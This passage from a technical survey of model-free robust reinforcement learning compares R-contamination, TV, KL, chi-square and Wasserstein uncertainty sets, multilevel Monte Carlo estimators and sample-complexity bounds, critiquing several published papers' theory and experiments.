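Roy and colleagues write each distribution in the uncertainty set as $p+x$, where the change $x$ comes from a region $U(s,a)$ and its entries sum to zero. The worst-case value then splits in two:

$$\min_{x\in U(s,a)}\sum_{y}\bigl(p(y)+x(y)\bigr)V(y) = \sum_{y}p(y)V(y) + \min_{x\in U(s,a)}\sum_{y}x(y)V(y).$$

A single transition gives an unbiased estimate of the first part. The second part would not involve $p$ at all, except that no probability may fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the changes open to nature depend on $p$. Roy and colleagues drop these limits. They replace $U$ with a larger proxy region $\hat U$, such as a ball or an ellipsoid of known size, and use the target

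$$r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') + \gamma\min_{x\in\hat U(s,a)}\sum_{y}x(y)V(y).$$

The designer has to choose the shape and size of $\hat U$ in advance. The last term is never positive, so it acts as a penalty, and it has a formula for simple regions. If nature may move up to $\sigma$ of probability, the penalty before discounting is $\sigma$ times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. In the running example (values 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), a radius of 0.2 gives $6.5-2=4.5$, which is the correct TV value. A radius of 0.6 gives 0.5, but the true worst-case value is 1. The formula's result is too low because it takes 0.6 of probability from the highest-value state, which has only 0.5, and so leaves that state with a probability of $-0.1$.

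The convergence theorem measures this excess by a number $\beta$. For each point of the proxy region, take the $L_1$ distance to the nearest point of the true region; $\beta$ is the largest such distance over all points and all state-action pairs. If $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$, the algorithm converges, and the error in its Q-values, as a fraction of the largest robust Q-value, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}.$$

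With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\beta=0.02$ this is $0.019/0.031$, or about 61%. Once $\beta$ exceeds 0.053, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Roy and colleagues point out that $\beta$ is zero when every nominal distribution is far enough from the limits. This is rare, because in most problems each action leads to only a few states. If a state-action pair can never reach some state, the proxy region still lets nature take $\sigma$ of probability away from that state, and a short calculation gives $\beta=2\sigma$. The figure of 61% therefore applies to a TV radius of only 0.01. At a radius of 0.2, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the condition requires a discount factor below $1/1.4$, or about 0.714.

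Wang and Zou object to this condition because it rules out the discount factors near 1 that people normally use. They also object that the relaxed set is no longer centred on the nominal model. The second objection seems mistaken, because $p+\hat U$ is still centred on $p$. The problem is that the relaxed set contains vectors that are not probability distributions.

### R-contamination Q-learning

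Wang and Zou's own algorithm needs no relaxation. It uses the R-contamination set, and its target is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\Bigl[(1-R)\,V(s') + R\min_{y}V(y)\Bigr].$$

The bracket is an unbiased estimate of the worst-case value. The worst case puts all the free probability on the lowest-valued state, so its value is $(1-R)\sum_y p(y)V(y)+R\min_y V(y)$, which is also the average of the bracket over draws of $s'$.

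The algorithm computes the minimum from the current Q-table rather than the sample, so the minimum adds no sampling noise. The algorithm needs no more memory than ordinary Q-learning. The designer has to supply $R$ and the list of states that nature can reach, because the minimum runs over that list.

Wang and Zou proved that the algorithm converges with probability 1 under the usual step-size conditions, for any discount factor below 1. They also bounded the number of transitions it needs from a single trajectory. To bring every Q-value within $\varepsilon$, up to constants and logarithms, it is enough to observe

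$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

transitions. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is again the long-run share of time at the least-visited pair, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the number of steps the process takes to forget where it started. The bound matches one for ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor, so by this measure robustness costs no extra data. Wang and Zou also extend the idea to policy evaluation with linear function approximation, through a robust form of gradient temporal-difference learning.

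The one-draw plug-in estimate for a TV set of radius $\sigma$ is this target with $R=\sigma$, which is why it averaged 5.2 instead of 4.5 in the running example. Learning the true TV value from a single trajectory requires running estimates like those described in a later section.

### What the convenience costs

In both updates, the term representing nature can be the same at every state-action pair. Adding a constant to every action's score does not change which action is best, although it can change how much weight future rewards receive.

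Take R-contamination first, with the same $R$ everywhere and every state within nature's reach. Write $m$ for the lowest robust value of any state. The robust Q-function satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{y}p(y)V(y) + \gamma R\,m.$$

Let $Q^\circ$ be the ordinary Q-function of the nominal model at the lower discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. Substituting $Q=Q^\circ+C$ into the equation shows that it holds when $C=\gamma Rm/(1-\gamma(1-R))$. Since $Q$ and $Q^\circ$ differ by a constant, they rank the actions in the same order in every state. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $R=0.2$, the robust policy is the ordinary policy for a discount factor of 0.76. A reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.60 at the original discount factor.

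This also means the robust algorithm is a slow way to find that policy. The gaps between actions are the same in both tables, so finding the policy takes the same accuracy in each. Judging by the first term of the bound above, ordinary Q-learning at 0.76 would need about 2,500 times fewer transitions than the robust algorithm at 0.95. This ratio compares upper bounds, so the real one may be much smaller, but there is no obvious reason to prefer the slower method if the aim is only to find the policy.

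*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves this equivalence and presents it as a sign of the set's "limited applicability". *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) reaches a similar result by assuming a fail state whose value is always zero, which makes the minimum zero and turns the robust update into the ordinary one at the shorter discount. That paper argues that the method still differs from rescaling the problem, because the designer should keep the original discount factor when setting constraint thresholds and testing the policy in changed environments. This is a fair point about constraints and evaluation, but it does not change which policy is best in an unconstrained problem.

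*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that R-contamination models random perturbations, adversarial attacks and outliers in the data well, and that it keeps the analysis tractable. If a disturbance can throw the system into its worst state from anywhere, the shorter horizon is the right response, since all the learner can do is collect rewards before the disturbance comes. But most people who want a robust policy probably want something else, such as a learner that keeps away from a cliff edge. An R-contaminated learner gains nothing by keeping away, because the disturbance can throw it off the cliff from any distance.

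Roy and colleagues' penalty has even less effect if the proxy region is the same for every pair. Let $D(V)$ be the size of the penalty before discounting. Because the entries of $x$ sum to zero, $D$ depends only on differences between values, and adding a constant to $V$ leaves it unchanged. If $Q^\circ$ is now the ordinary Q-function at the original discount, the algorithm's limit is

$$Q^\circ(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D(V^\circ).$$

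The greedy policy is the same one that ordinary Q-learning finds. Exact sweeps of this update also converge for a region of any size, so the condition on the discount factor is unnecessary in the one case where the penalty has no effect.

Roy and colleagues state in their introduction that the ordinary algorithms converge to policies that may be arbitrarily worse than the robust optimum. The supporting remark in their paper shows only that the ordinary Q-values can be far from the robust ones, and a large gap that is equal everywhere leaves the policy unchanged. Their penalty can change the policy only if the uncertainty region varies between state-action pairs, in which case the designer has to know where the nominal model is less reliable.

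In an example with two actions, the first leads to the three outcomes of the running example, and the second always leads to a state worth 6.5. Both actions have the same nominal mean, and state values range from 0 to 10.

| Worst case | Risky action | Certain action |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| R-contamination, $R=0.2$ | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| TV penalty without probability limits, radius 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
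| TV set, radius 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Chi-square set, radius 0.16 | 4.94 | 6.5 |

Under the TV and chi-square sets, the action with a certain outcome has the higher worst-case value. The two convenient updates give the actions equal values, as the nominal model does.

### Where the experimental gains may come from

Both papers nevertheless report that their robust learners beat ordinary Q-learning. Roy and colleagues ran theirs on standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. The tasks included CartPole, Taxi and FrozenLake, where the learner crosses a grid with holes in it. During training, each action had a small probability of being followed by a jump to a random state, but they tested the learners in the true environment. They chose the size of the proxy region by a line search with tenfold cross-validation, then compared the best robust model with the ordinary one.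 The average score varied erratically with the size of the region, which they attributed to the small samples in the search.

Wang and Zou used a similar design on FrozenLake and CartPole. They trained both learners in an environment that jumped to a uniformly random state with probability $p_{\text{jump}}$ after each action, and tested them without the jumps. Over 30 runs, the robust learner generally received much more reward, and the difference grew as $p_{\text{jump}}$ and $R$ increased.

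In theory, there should be no such lead in the long run. A uniformly random jump adds another constant, the average value of all states, to the Bellman equation. Ordinary Q-learning in the perturbed environment therefore converges to the optimal policy for the test environment at discount $\gamma(1-p_{\text{jump}})$. The robust learner's policy is optimal at $\gamma(1-p_{\text{jump}})(1-R)$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $p_{\text{jump}}=R=0.2$, these discounts are 0.76 and 0.61. If the test discounts rewards at 0.95, the robust learner's discount is further from the correct value than ordinary Q-learning's.

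Something outside the theory must produce the gains, and there are several candidates.

- The tasks end. Q-learning programs usually fix the value of a finished episode at zero, so constants apply only while the episode lasts. Roy and colleagues' penalty then becomes a cost per step, which can change the policy. In the perturbed FrozenLake, a random jump may land near the goal, so an unfinished episode has some value that it lacks in the test. A lower discount shrinks this misleading bonus.
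- Training is finite. With a shorter horizon, errors have fewer steps over which to accumulate, so the learner may reach a decent policy sooner.
- A penalty lowers the scores of actions the learner has tried relative to those it has not, which can encourage exploration if the learner picks actions by their scores. This could matter for Roy and colleagues' results but not for Wang and Zou's, since their behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random.
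- Picking the best of several region sizes from noisy scores favours the robust learner somewhat.

It is hard to tell how much each of these contributes. For R-contamination, one could check this by running ordinary Q-learning at discount $\gamma(1-R)$ with the same number of transitions. If it did as well, the gains would have little to do with robustness.

Wang and Zou's third experiment is closer to the problem their algorithm solves. They compared it on Taxi with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second learner acts as nature and the two train in turns. The test environment sent the taxi to the lowest-valued state with a fixed probability after each action. Their algorithm collected more reward, and its results varied less between runs. Both methods optimise for the same worst case here, so the result is mainly evidence that reading the minimum from a table is faster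 and more stable than training an opponent to find it.

### Penalties on the spread of values

A more general family of closed forms comes from sets that limit the size of the change $x$ in some norm. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for an $L_p$ ball of radius $\rho$ the worst-case value is the nominal mean minus $\rho$ times a measure of how spread out the values are:

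$$\sum_{y}p(y)V(y) - \rho\,\min_{\omega}\lVert V-\omega\rVert_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where the $p$ in the exponents is the order of the norm, not the nominal distribution. The proof is short. Since the entries of $x$ sum to zero, subtracting any number $\omega$ from all the values leaves $\sum_y x(y)V(y)$ unchanged. Hölder's inequality then says that nature can lower the mean by at most $\rho\lVert V-\omega\rVert_q$. The best choice of $\omega$ gives the tightest limit, and nature can attain it.

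Three cases have simple formulas.

| Norm limiting the change | Spread of the values | Radius | Worst-case value in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | half the gap between highest and lowest | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| $L_2$ | square root of the summed squared deviations from the plain average | 0.2 | 5.09 |
| $L_\infty$ | sum of the top half minus sum of the bottom half | 0.1 | 5.5 |

An $L_1$ radius of 0.4 is a TV radius of 0.2, so the first row gives 4.5 again. For other values of $p$, a binary search over $\omega$ finds the spread. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the result to arbitrary norms, but the spread then has no closed form and requires numerical convex optimisation.

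The spread does not depend on the nominal distribution. Kumar and colleagues note that a learner could estimate the spread online, which would make a model-free version possible. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) remarks that R-contamination closely resembles the $L_1$ case. With a common radius, though, the $L_1$ penalty is the same as Roy and colleagues' and leaves the policy unchanged, whereas R-contamination at least shortens the horizon.

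Earlier work by Derman and colleagues derived a similar penalty without requiring the changes to sum to zero. The penalty then depends on the norm of $V$ itself instead of its spread, which Kumar and colleagues consider unrealistic. In the running example with the $L_2$ norm, adding 100 to every value leaves the spread at 7.1 but raises the norm from 11 to 182. The penalty would therefore be much larger even though the differences between outcomes are the same.

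Kumar and colleagues keep every distribution valid by assuming that the radius is small enough, which is a demanding assumption. For the $L_1$ ball, the equivalent TV radius cannot exceed the smallest next-state probability, so a single outcome with probability 0.01 limits it to 0.01, and an impossible transition would reduce it to zero. They therefore also treat "forbidden transitions", where nature may not use next states that the nominal model rules out. The spread then covers only the states that a given pair can reach. In the two-action example, this gives 4.5 for the risky action and 6.5 for the certain one, so the penalty now distinguishes between them. However, the learner must be given, or record as it goes, the next states each pair can reach.

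A common radius can also matter if nature has one budget per state and must divide it among the actions. For these state-rectangular sets, Kumar and colleagues multiply the penalty by the $L_q$ norm of the policy's action probabilities. For $L_1$ sets, this norm is the largest of those probabilities. This is why, in the earlier example with two equally good actions, always taking the same action guaranteed 8 and tossing a coin guaranteed 9. The penalty is 2 when the largest probability is 1, and tossing a coin halves both.

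Finding the best policy needs only the Q-values before the penalty, sorted from highest to lowest. With an $L_1$ budget and a full penalty of $c$, the robust value of the state is the largest of

$$\frac{Q_1+\dots+Q_k-c}{k}$$

over $k$, and the policy chooses evenly among the top $k$ actions. The second action enters the mix when its score is within $c$ of the best. Since each $Q_i$ is an ordinary average over next states, one transition still gives an unbiased target. This partly gets round the difficulty that an action has no worst-case value of its own in such problems, although it relies on the same small radius.

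### A finite list of candidate models

Sometimes the designer has only a few alternatives in mind, such as two rival estimates of the same process or a handful of stress scenarios. Sester and Decker (2026), in *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty*, let the uncertainty set at each state-action pair be a list of $N$ candidate distributions. The inner minimisation then means taking the smallest of $N$ averages, and the candidate may change at every step.

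The worst-case value is the minimum of several averages, which is not an average, so one draw from each candidate distribution is not enough to estimate it without bias. Suppose the candidates in the running example are the nominal distribution, with mean 6.5, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with mean 4.5. The worst-case value is 4.5. Drawing once from each and keeping the lower value gives 3.15 on average, because the candidate with the higher mean can still produce the lower draw.

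Sester and Decker avoid this error by separating the choice of candidate from the draw that updates the table. Their algorithm does the following at each visit to a pair.

1. It uses the next-state frequencies recorded so far to work out which candidate has the lowest expected target.
2. It draws a next state from every candidate.
3. It updates the Q-value with the draw from the candidate chosen in step 1, and moves to that state.
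4. It adds all the draws to the recorded frequencies.

The draw in step 3 is fresh, so it is an unbiased sample from the chosen candidate. If the records lead to the wrong choice of candidate, the target is too high on average, but these mistakes disappear as the frequencies settle. Sester and Decker proved that the Q-values converge to the robust Q-function if the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

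The method requires a simulator for each candidate and stores up to $NS^2A$ frequencies. These form $N$ estimated transition models, so the method is not model-free in the sense used here. If the designer can write down the candidate probabilities, the algorithm does not need to estimate them, but then it is given the models from the start. The error bound contains the two terms one would expect from ordinary Q-learning and a third term for the estimated frequencies, which grows with the square root of the number of states. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of candidates.

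The advantage is control over which distributions count as plausible. Sester and Decker give the example of a coin that may be fair or moderately biased. A symmetric ball around the fair coin is too conservative here because it also has to include distributions beyond the two candidates, such as a coin biased the other way. Sester and Decker instead attribute the excess caution to the many unintended distributions between the candidates, but these are harmless because a mixture of two candidates never has a lower mean than the worse of the two.

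A finite list can also approximate a continuous set. For a family with one unknown parameter, such as a success probability between two limits, a modest grid of parameter values is often enough. For a Wasserstein ball, Sester and Decker use all distributions in the ball whose probabilities are multiples of $1/n$, and their error bound shrinks as $n$ grows. But the number of such distributions rises quickly with the number of states. With $n=10$, there are 66 for three states and 92,378 for ten, including those outside the ball.

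### Rare attacks on the learner's actions

A different way to keep the target simple is to let nature interfere with the action instead of the transition. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, consider rare events in which an attacker takes control for a step, or a component fails. Their "κ-operator" replaces the usual next-state value, and the target becomes

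$$r(s,a) + \gamma\Bigl[(1-\varkappa)\max_{b}Q(s',b) + \varkappa\min_{b}Q(s',b)\Bigr],$$

where $\varkappa$ is the probability of an attack. The minimum is over the actions available in the observed next state. The bracket is therefore a known function of $s'$, and one draw estimates its average without bias. Klima and colleagues proved convergence for any fixed $\varkappa$, using the fact that a weighted average of a maximum and a minimum never enlarges the distance between two tables.

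Unlike in R-contamination, the worst-case term in this target depends on the state the learner reaches. Suppose the best action in a state beside a cliff is worth $-10$ and the worst, stepping over the edge, is worth $-110$. With $\varkappa=0.1$, the state is valued at $-20$. A state further from the edge, whose best and worst actions are worth $-11$ and $-13$, is valued at $-11.2$. The learner therefore prefers the second state, even though its best action is worth slightly less.

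Klima and colleagues saw this behaviour in a grid with puddles, where two learners jointly steered one robot. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and each puddle a penalty of 100. Ordinary Q-learning found a six-move path. With $\varkappa=0.01$, the robust learner found a different six-move path further from the puddles, and with $\varkappa=0.1$ it took a detour of eight moves. After 100,000 training episodes without attacks, they tested the policies with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, setting $\varkappa$ to the true probability each time. Robust Q-learning did best over the whole range. On a simpler cliff-walking task with few alternative routes, the gains were smaller, and some non-robust methods did about as well.

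The designer has to know the attack probability and how the attacker behaves. The formula above assumes an attacker who always picks the worst action. The general version allows any list of policies that might take control, including random failures, with a probability for each. The learner never has to experience an attack in training, which is useful when attacks are rare or dangerous. Klima and colleagues also trained with $\varkappa=0.1$ while the true attack probability ranged from 0.025 to 0.2, and their methods still beat the alternatives in most cases. Errors in the attack probability may therefore matter less than errors in the kind of threat. The method does not directly protect against changes in the dynamics that no action could imitate, such as a floor becoming more slippery.

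## Estimating the worst case from repeated simulator draws

With a generative model, the learner can estimate the worst case from several draws at once. In the simplest method, a minibatch plug-in, the learner draws $n$ next states for each state-action pair, updates the Q-value with the plug-in estimate from those draws, and then discards them. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* analyses this method for KL sets. Because the learner handles one pair at a time, it only has to store the Q-table and the next-state frequencies for the current pair.

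### How fast the bias shrinks

The running example has values 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so two draws can give six different samples, ignoring order. The table gives the plug-in estimate for each sample under a chi-square radius of 0.16 and a TV radius of 0.2.

| Two draws | Probability | Chi-square estimate | TV estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.09 | 5 | 4 |
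| 10 and 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 8 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.30 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | | 5.68 | 4.79 |
| True worst-case value | | 4.94 | 4.5 |

The second draw cuts the excess from 1.56 to 0.74 for chi-square and from 0.7 to 0.29 for TV. The chi-square excess then falls to 0.31 with four draws and is roughly $0.95/n$ for larger batches. The TV excess falls faster, to 0.03 with five draws. When at least a fifth of the draws are 10, the TV estimate is the sample mean minus 2, which is unbiased. The excess comes only from samples with fewer 10s, which quickly become rare as the batch grows.

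TV is harder when the probability of the top state is close to the radius. If both were 0.2, nature could remove all of the top state's probability in some samples but not in others. The worst-case value has a kink at that point, so the bias shrinks only at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

The rate at which the bias shrinks with the batch size $n$ matters because Q-learning averages noise over all its updates, while the bias depends only on $n$. The number of sweeps in the KL analysis grows like $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. If the bias is of order $1/n$, a batch of order $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, and the total number of draws is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary Q-learning. If the bias is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the batch must grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the total like $1/\varepsilon^3$. A model-based learner avoids this problem because it pools its draws.

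Minibatches reduce memory use but not computation. Every update still solves a scalar dual problem, and the analysis uses on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon)$ sweeps. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 sweeps before constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 88 for planning on an estimated model.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

*Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) removed the bias altogether for KL sets by using multilevel Monte Carlo. At each state-action pair, the learner draws a batch of random size and uses the difference between large-batch and small-batch estimates as a correction.

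1. It picks a level $N$ at random, where level $n$ has probability $p_n = g(1-g)^n$ for $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and a fixed $g$ between 0 and 1.
2. It draws $2^{N+1}$ next states.
3. It computes the plug-in estimate from all the draws, then from the odd-numbered and even-numbered draws separately. The correction $\Delta_N$ is the full-sample estimate minus the average of the two half-sample estimates.
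4. It uses $V(s'_1) + \Delta_N/p_N$ as its estimate of the worst-case value, where $s'_1$ is the first draw.

To see why the bias cancels, let $E_m$ be the average plug-in estimate with $m$ draws. The average of $\Delta_n$ is $E_{2^{n+1}} - E_{2^n}$. Dividing by $p_n$ makes up for how seldom level $n$ occurs, so the estimator's mean is

$$E_1 + (E_2 - E_1) + (E_4 - E_2) + (E_8 - E_4) + \cdots$$

The intermediate terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the limit of $E_m$ as the sample size grows, which is the true worst-case value. For the chi-square set in the running example, the sum starts at 6.5, the first two corrections average $-0.82$ and $-0.43$, and all the later ones together add $-0.31$, giving 4.94.

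The base term must be the one-draw plug-in estimate. This equals the first draw's value for KL and chi-square sets but not for TV sets, where using the first draw's value would make the estimator 1.3 too high on average.

A single estimate can be far off. Suppose $g=5/8$, the level is 0 and the draws are 0 and then 10. The full-sample chi-square estimate is 3 and the half-sample average is 5, so the correction is $(3-5)/0.625=-3.2$. The estimate is then also $-3.2$, even though no state has a negative value. The method also solves three scalar dual problems per update, whereas a minibatch method solves one.

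### Choosing the level probabilities

The choice of $g$ decides how often large batches occur. The expected number of next-state draws is

$$\sum_{n\ge0} g(1-g)^n\,2^{n+1} = \frac{2g}{2g-1},$$

which is finite only for $g>1/2$. With a smaller $g$, the batch size doubles from level to level faster than the probability falls.

The variance sets a limit from the other side. The mean square of the correction term is $\sum_n \mathbb{E}[\Delta_n^2]/p_n$, so the corrections have to shrink faster than the square root of the probabilities. The frequencies in the full sample are the average of those in the two halves. If the worst-case value depends smoothly on the frequencies, the first-order errors therefore cancel in $\Delta_n$. This leaves second-order errors of order $2^{-n}$, with mean squares of order $4^{-n}$. The sum then behaves like

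$$\frac1g\sum_{n\ge0}\Bigl(\frac{1}{4(1-g)}\Bigr)^n,$$

which is finite only for $g<3/4$. Values of $g$ between 1/2 and 3/4 therefore give both a finite expected number of draws and a finite variance.

At a kink, the first-order errors do not cancel, so the mean square of $\Delta_n$ shrinks only like $2^{-n}$. A finite variance then requires $g<1/2$, and no value of $g$ satisfies both conditions.

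Liu and colleagues chose $g$ below 1/2 and proved that their estimator is unbiased with finite variance and that the Q-values converge for any KL radius. However, the expected number of draws per update is infinite. They tested several values of $g$ on an inventory problem with 66 feasible state-action pairs, averaging five runs for each. With $g=0.49$, the learner used 2.96 million samples, or about 24 per update. With $g=0.6$, which is outside the range of their theorem, it used 0.82 million, or 6.7 per update. All tested values led to the same ordering policy.

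Wang and colleagues moved $g$ to between 1/2 and 3/4. The product of expected draws and variance is smallest at $g\approx0.646$, and they used $5/8$, which takes five next-state draws per update on average. Their rewards are also random and uncertain, so each update needs another five draws for the rewards. In 300 runs on a smaller inventory problem, this version reached a lower error than the original for the same number of samples, and its results varied less.

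### Finite-sample bounds for KL sets

A finite expected cost per update made a finite-sample bound possible. Wang and colleagues proved that the expected total number of draws is at most of order

$$\frac{SA}{\delta^4\,p_{\min}^6\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability of any next state or reward. This was the first such bound for a model-free robust method, and it is very loose. It goes to infinity as the radius $\delta$ shrinks, although the problem then turns into ordinary Q-learning. Wang and colleagues expect the true dependence on a small radius to disappear. Their experiments also suggest $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$.

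The proof needs a smooth dual, which the paper ensures by assuming $1-e^{-\delta}\le p_{\min}/2$. In the running example, this limits the radius $\delta$ to at most 0.105, below the 0.16 used so far. The paper conjectures that the restriction is unnecessary.

The minibatch analysis improves on this bound by removing the dependence on $\delta$ and lowering the power of $1/p_{\min}$ from 6 to 3, but it imposes the severe restriction $\delta<p_{\min}/24$. For a small KL radius, nature lowers the mean by about $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations, so the largest reduction allowed is about $\sqrt{p_{\min}/12}$ standard deviations. In the running example, the worst-case value can fall only from 6.5 to about 6.0. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, the reduction is at most 3% of a standard deviation, which provides hardly any robustness. The paper argues for small radii because large ones produce overly conservative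 policies. However, its tests at $\delta=0.1$, outside the permitted range, also showed the usual convergence rate, so the restriction may be mostly an artifact of the proof.

The variance-reduced version lowers the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as well. It adapts a method that Wainwright developed for ordinary Q-learning, and it works in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner freezes its current table $\hat Q$ and uses one large batch per pair to estimate the robust update of $\hat Q$. Call this estimate $\widetilde{\mathcal T}\hat Q$. It then runs many cheap updates with the target

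$$\widehat{\mathcal T}_k Q - \widehat{\mathcal T}_k\hat Q + \widetilde{\mathcal T}\hat Q,$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal T}_k$ is the plug-in update from a fresh small batch. The first two terms use the same draws, so most of their error cancels while $Q$ stays near $\hat Q$. The contraction property guarantees that if the tables differ by at most $b$, this difference is within $2\gamma b$ of the exact one for any draws. Small batches are therefore accurate enough for the change in the table, and only the large batch has to be accurate for its level. The bound on the error halves with each epoch, and the large batch grows fourfold.

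In the paper's comparison on a four-state problem, variance-reduced learning had the smallest errors. Multilevel Monte Carlo did slightly better on average than plain minibatches, but its error curve was much rougher.

### Cutting off the high levels

*Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* adds a threshold to the multilevel method and removes the restriction on the radius. If the random level exceeds a maximum $L$, the learner uses a simpler estimate that needs few draws. In the version described here, that estimate is the base term without the correction.

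Stopping the sum of corrections at level $L$ makes the estimator biased, because its mean is then the same as that of a plug-in estimate from $2^{L+1}$ draws. More updates do not remove this bias, and $L$ has to be chosen in advance for the required accuracy. However, the bias falls exponentially as $L$ rises, while the expected number of draws can grow very slowly.

Taking $g=1/2$ shows why. Level $n$ then has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$ and needs $2^{n+1}$ draws, so each level adds one draw to the expected number per update. Even at a kink, each level adds at most a constant to the variance. With $L=9$, the learner uses about ten draws on average and gets the bias of a batch of 1,024. For the chi-square set in the running example, that bias is about 0.001. The expected draws per update and the variance both grow in proportion to $L$, which grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the total number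 of draws stays near $1/\varepsilon^2$ without any smoothness condition. Occasional updates still need 1,024 draws, and the estimates are noisier than those from a full batch of that size.

The table compares the resulting bounds per state-action pair, omitting the common factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, constants and logarithms. The last column uses $p_{\min}=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and, for bounds that depend on $\delta$, $\delta=0.004$.

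| Method | Uncertainty set | Bound | Condition on the radius | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel | KL | $\delta^{-4}p_{\min}^{-6}(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ | $1-e^{-\delta}\le p_{\min}/2$ | $4\times10^{20}$ |
| Minibatch | KL | $p_{\min}^{-3}(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ | $\delta<p_{\min}/24$ | $10^8$ |
| Variance-reduced | KL | $p_{\min}^{-3}(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ | $\delta<p_{\min}/24$ | $10^7$ |
| Variance-reduced | Chi-square | $p_{\min}^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ | $\delta<p_{\min}$ | $10^6$ |
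| Multilevel with threshold | KL | $p_{\min}^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ | none | $10^7$ |
| Multilevel with threshold | TV, chi-square | $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ | none | $10^5$ |

These are upper bounds, and the experiments suggest that the early ones are far too high. For KL sets, the variance-reduced bound is lower than the thresholded one when $p_{\min}$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, and higher otherwise. The thresholded chi-square bound must contain a hidden constant that depends on the radius, because Shi and colleagues' lower bound for chi-square sets keeps growing with the radius.

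Model-based learning still has a much lower sample bound for TV. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a radius of at most 0.1, its bound is 1,000 in the units of the table. Jiao and Li have since narrowed the gap with a different kind of Q-learning that also works without a simulator, described in the next section. With a simulator, their bound is $1/((1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\})$, or 10,000 in the same example.

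The thresholded method's dual formula for TV is worth checking before implementation. The paper defines TV distance with a factor of one half, as this report does, but its penalty term has $\sigma/2$ where Shi and colleagues have $\sigma$. In the running example, the printed formula gives 5.5 for a radius of 0.2, which is the correct value for a radius of 0.1.

### Wasserstein sets

In a Wasserstein set, moving probability farther between states uses up more of the radius. Suppose the three next states in the running example lie on a line, one unit apart. With a radius of 0.2, nature can move 0.2 of probability one step down, which lowers the mean from 6.5 to 5.5. Like TV sets, Wasserstein sets can include next states to which the nominal model gives zero probability, which is useful when that model comes from limited historical data.

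The scalar dual has a convenient form for sampling. With distance $d$ and radius $\epsilon$, the worst-case value is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\Bigl[\min_y\bigl(V(y)+\lambda\, d(s',y)\bigr)\Bigr] - \lambda\epsilon\Bigr\}.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the nominal distribution enters only through an average, so one draw gives an unbiased estimate of that average. In the running example, the best $\lambda$ is 5, and the learner needs to know $p$ only to find this value.

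Neufeld and Sester's *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* takes the reference distribution as an input. At each step, the algorithm uses a numerical solver to find the best $\lambda$ under this distribution, then updates the visited entry using a single draw. Neufeld and Sester proved that the Q-values converge to the robust Q-function. The distribution may be an estimate, but the learner must have it before training starts, so the method is not model-free in the sense used here. The algorithm also unnecessarily updates with a noisy estimate of the robust target, since the maximum that the solver computes is already the exact target and a planner could put it straight into the table.

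The experiments test the value of robustness more than the efficiency of learning. In one of them, the learner bets on whether the next toss of ten coins will show more or fewer heads than the last, with fair coins as the reference. With $\epsilon=1$, the uncertainty set contains the binomial distributions with a probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. Over 100,000 rounds with a probability of 0.4, the ordinary policy earned 22,892 dollars and the robust one 4,387. At 0.3, which is outside the set, the ordinary policy lost 1,567 dollars and the robust one earned 11,091. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the worst distribution in the set, because that distribution need not be binomial. But among the binomial distributions tested, the robust policy did better only when the true distribution was outside the set.

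Neufeld and Sester also compared their policy with the KL policy from Liu and colleagues' inventory problem. Neufeld and Sester's policy had lower costs in most of the perturbed environments. It is hard to conclude much from this because the two radii are not comparable and the discount factors differed (0.45 and 0.9).

### Average reward without a discount

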